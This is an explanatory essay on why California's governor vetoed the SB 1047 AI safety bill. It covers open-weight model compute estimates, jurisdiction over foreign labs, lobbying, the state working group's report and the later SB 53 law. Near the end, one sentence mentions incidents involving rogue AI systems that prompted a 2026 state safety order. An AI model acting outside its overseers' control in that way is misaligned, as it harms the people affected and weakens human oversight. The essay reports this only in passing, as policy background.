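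The most likely exception is Moonshot's Kimi K3, for which there seems to be no public estimate of training compute. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, and the rule of thumb for training compute counts only those. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 160 trillion tokens. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, implies about 33 trillion tokens. With that much text, K3 would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning and other later training would add to the total, but it would have to be five times as large to reach the threshold. Several other open models from 2026, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, also have no compute figure in Epoch's table.

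xAI could still produce the first clear case. Epoch AI puts its Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold. When xAI published the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. He confirmed the plan in February 2026, as TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* reports, but the weights do not appear to have come out since. Musk, whose company was therefore closest to publishing a covered model, had supported SB 1047.

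An old model like Grok 3 might have been fairly safe to publish even under the bill. The bill's exclusion for publicly available information applied to information available from "sources other than a covered model", and a strong open model below the threshold would arguably be such a source. If so, each capable release from DeepSeek or Moonshot would have reduced the legal risk for a larger American lab publishing its own model.

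### Foreign developers

Most of those releases came from China, and California probably could not have done much about them, even though the bill applied on paper. In the California Legislature's final text, a developer is any "person" who trains a covered model, and a person can be any company or nongovernmental group. Neither definition requires an office, a customer or a server in California. The definition of critical infrastructure does mention effects "in the state", but the other critical harms do not require a link to California.

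Andreessen Horowitz thought this was a legal defect. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and the Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere. The firm concluded that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, although Wiener had told it otherwise. A court would probably have looked for a real connection to California, such as selling access to Californians. Posting weights on a website that Californians can visit is a weaker connection.

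Even if California had won a lawsuit against a company with no American assets, it would have had trouble enforcing the judgment. The bill also gave the state no way to stop Californians from downloading the weights, because a website that hosts a model is not its developer. If Mistral, in France, wanted to do business in California, the state could have enforced the law against it more easily than against Moonshot, in Beijing. If the thresholds had ever begun to affect open models, they would have affected American labs first.

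### Open-weight releases since the veto

In June 2024, before Llama 3.1 came out, Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, had developed the largest downloadable models, according to *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024). Two years later, Chinese labs had replaced them. Moonshot AI, one of those labs, says in *Kimi K3* that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months.

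Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described K3 as narrowing the gap with American models just as businesses were questioning what Anthropic and OpenAI charge. Within hours of its launch on July 16, K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind test of web coding, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

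Open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier overall. Epoch AI put their lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

American companies have moved both toward and away from open weights. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill while keeping its best models closed, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Meta became more cautious. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, under API access, which means other companies can use it over the internet but cannot download its weights. Muse Spark scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index than GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of that summer, though the margins of error overlap.

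Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, The Next Web reported. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open models, according to The Rundown AI. Epoch's data has no compute estimate for either model. Large 4's size alone doesn't show whether its training reached 10^26 operations. With all trillion weights active, it would reach that level after about 17 trillion tokens, but models this large usually activate only a small fraction of their weights for each token.

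All this activity is weak evidence that the veto made a difference. The releases with known estimates were below SB 1047's threshold and would have been free of its duties anyway, and many came from labs that California could hardly have reached. Releases also continued after SB 53, a lighter California law, took effect in January 2026. Meta's retreat is also weak evidence for the other side, since the company pulled back without SB 1047 in force and may have had commercial reasons.

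No lab is known to have released an open-weight model above 10^26 operations, although labs were free to do so. Cost, competition, a shortage of chips and concern about misuse could each explain that, so it isn't evidence of what the bill would have prevented. SB 1047 might have added another reason to hold back, but measuring its effect would require finding a lab that was ready to publish a covered model and would have changed its mind because of the law, and no such lab has come forward.

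## Did Newsom veto the bill to protect open source?

Open source was probably one of Newsom's concerns, but he didn't give it as a reason for the veto. Twelve days before the veto, he said on stage that he was worried about the bill's effect on the open-source community. His official explanation doesn't mention open source or model weights, and a law based on its main argument would cover more open-weight developers than SB 1047.

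### The veto message

In a letter to the State Senate on September 29, Newsom (2024) first objected to the bill's thresholds of cost and computing power. By covering only the largest models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He had a point, because training compute is only a rough guide to danger. But this is an argument for adding smaller models to the bill, and the veto instead left models of every size free of the bill's duties.

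Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This describes SB 1047 poorly, because the bill's duties depended on whether a model could cause critical harm. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not functions.

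Newsom's third complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he presumably meant measuring how their abilities are growing. He contrasted the bill with the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and with risk studies by his own agencies. This argument favors neither open nor closed models. It would support stricter rules for published weights if the evidence showed they were dangerous.

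Newsom sided with Wiener on other points. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that opponents had called the fears behind the bill alarmist and said it intruded on the federal government's national security role. Newsom rejected both arguments and said a California-only approach might well be justified.

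### What his argument would mean for open models

A law that met Newsom's first and main objection would cover more open-source AI than the bill he vetoed. If the Legislature had dropped the cost condition and lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the level in the European Union's AI Act, the law would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, by Epoch AI's estimates. Both were open-weight models already available when Newsom wrote. A threshold low enough to include small, specialized models would also have reached startups and university groups that the vetoed bill left alone.

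The veto can also be read as friendlier to open source. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and many people would count open models as part of that innovation. His emphasis on deployment could also help those who publish models. If a hospital used a downloaded model to decide which patients to see first, a rule based on deployment might put the duties on the hospital rather than the lab. His call for "severe consequences for bad actors" could likewise mean punishing people who misuse models. Andrew Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, quoted the passage about evidence with approval.

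Whether such a rule would spare publishers depends on what counts as deployment. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who releases weights is making a model available for use in California, and that lawmakers would target open models once people used them to break the new rules. The idea of regulating uses also alarmed Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. He noted that one of Newsom's executive orders already made would-be state contractors document every use of generative AI.

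### The remark at Dreamforce

The best evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect open source is a remark he made on September 17, 2024, to Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. Newsom said it was hard to regulate AI without discouraging risk-taking, and that SB 1047 made this harder because of its outsized potential impact "and the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes the remark and credits it to TechCrunch.

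He said this almost three weeks after the Legislature passed the bill, so unlike Fei-Fei Li's op-ed and Andreessen Horowitz's letter, his remark came when he had the final text. It shows that he took the open-source objection seriously, whether or not he had the bill's details right.

But the word "particularly" makes open source one example of a broader worry. Newsom also talked that day about California's position in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that", he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He returned to that point in the veto message when he demanded evidence, but he did not repeat his remark about open source.

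We can only guess why Newsom left open source out of his veto message. Kohler and Klaus report that the bill's supporters said amendments had largely settled the open-source concerns. Newsom's staff may have come to agree. He may also have thought a veto on safety grounds would be easier to defend.

### Pressure from politicians and investors

Newsom heard the open-source objection from several sources. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* lists Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the U.S. House, among the critics who said the bill would "kill California tech". Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Pelosi cited Li's op-ed and the letter from eight California Democrats in Congress to explain her opposition. Lovely also points out that Li had not told her readers that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her company.

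A petition called *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto the bill because it "would stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Its organizers last updated the list of signatures on September 16, the day before Dreamforce. They gave the year as 2023, evidently by mistake, since the bill did not exist then. Newsom's wording was similar to the petition's, but "chilling effect" is a common phrase in American politics, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

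The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* describes Newsom's ties to the industry. Benioff is the godfather of his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

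Newsom described his decision as unsettled. Backstage at the conference, he watched two experts argue for and against the bill, and he told the newspaper that it was the kind where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". His remark makes it plausible that late lobbying affected the result, but we can't tell from it who that person was or whether they talked about open source.

Newsom did not always do what technology companies wanted. In the same year as the veto, he signed a bill limiting "addictive feeds" for minors, which the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed. Todd O'Boyle of that group told the Times that the industry would have liked Newsom to act differently on plenty of issues.

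### Did anyone believe the stated reason?

Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation that the bill didn't go far enough. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. He suggested instead that Newsom feared for industry and innovation, that companies had lobbied him successfully, or that Newsom was thinking of his presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper also blamed lobbyists and predicted that Newsom would veto a broader bill too. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, asked why Newsom had never told Wiener's office that the bill didn't go far enough. Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who would say that Newsom meant at least some of his veto message.

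These doubts are reasonable, since Newsom went from worrying that the bill would chill smaller players to complaining that it left out smaller models. But the alternative explanations are inferences from his circumstances, and nobody has produced a document or a witness showing why he vetoed the bill. Not all of them support the open-source claim, either. If lobbying swayed him, it could have been Google's or OpenAI's.

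### The working group's report

Newsom chose two other academics to lead his advisory group with Li: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published its findings on June 17, 2025, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group took no position on any particular bill.

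The group agreed with part of Newsom's message on thresholds. It advised against using training compute alone, because compute shows little about how people will distribute and use a model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. It thought compute might work best as a cheap first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. It considered thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential models, and its example was DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

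The group found thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's actual impact more promising. But it noted that developers often don't know how people are using their models, "especially in the case of open models", so someone else might have to monitor the market if thresholds were based on impact. It also suggested that lawmakers might want to set different duties for original developers and for those who modify their models. These suggestions account for how open models work but don't include an exemption for them.

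Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They said evidence that models could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown since the veto, and even since their draft in March. They cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Newsom had asked for evidence, and his own experts told him that it indicated greater risk.

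### The bill he signed a year later

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. That law is the best test of his stated reasons because it repeats several features he had criticized. The details below come from the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

| Newsom's objection in 2024 | The law he signed in 2025 |
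| --- | --- |
| SB 1047 selected models by cost and compute | SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at any cost. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| It left out smaller models that might be as dangerous | SB 53 leaves them out too. The Legislature found that they might need a further law in the future |
| It ignored where a system was deployed | The duties do not depend on whether the setting is high-risk |
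| It lacked an empirical basis | Developers must report serious incidents, and a state department recommends updates to the definitions each year |

Only the last of these objections got a substantial answer. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when developers who cross it mostly have to publish documents, and the working group had allowed for compute as a first filter. That defense is fair, but it implies that the thresholds alone did not make SB 1047 unacceptable. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers.

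SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to publish or report what the law requires. The law has no shutdown requirement, general duty of reasonable care or ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also creates no new liability for harm done by a model, although existing negligence law still applies.

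The law has no exemption for open weights, but it adds few requirements for labs that publish them. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing weights. This is the broad meaning Mowshowitz had warned about. A lab that publishes a model above the threshold must therefore issue a transparency report by the time of release, including summaries of its risk assessments if it is a large developer. Its framework has to cover the security of weights only if they are "unreleased". A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model with little compute probably has no duties, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the startup itself has used.

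In the earlier example, a criminal uses a startup's altered copy to do $600 million of damage to a water system. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued the original lab if it had neglected its duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this attack, because it requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The definition also covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Even after a larger, autonomous attack, the lab would probably only have to file an incident report with the state, unless it had also failed to follow its framework or misled the public.

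This lighter approach came partly from bargaining. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying. SB 53 is therefore equally consistent with Newsom wanting to protect open source from liability and with him wanting to protect AI companies in general. The second motive would also explain why the bill gives closed labs relief.

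### What Newsom and a16z said about SB 53

Newsom told the Senate in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law built on the working group's report and offered a blueprint for other states. He wanted California to align its rules with any federal standards that were at least as protective. In the public announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the law balanced safety with the growth of the industry. Neither statement mentioned the 2024 veto or open source. He does not appear to have named open source as the reason for the veto since then.

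Andreessen Horowitz also objected to the new law. Collin McCune, who speaks for the firm on policy, warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", as Project Liberty (2025) reported. Before the signing, the firm's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer had argued that many state AI bills risked violating the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Neither objection includes the firm's prominent 2024 warning that a California law would crush open-source research.

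### Back toward mandatory rules

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

Newsom has also moved closer to the bill he vetoed. In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI systems, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. On November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

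The order is some evidence that he meant what he wrote in 2024 about needing safety protocols, and it counts against Piper's view that he had no plan for AI at all. It doesn't prove that his stated reasons were complete, since the politics of AI safety had also changed. But it makes the veto harder to describe as a lasting decision to spare developers, open or closed, from such rules.
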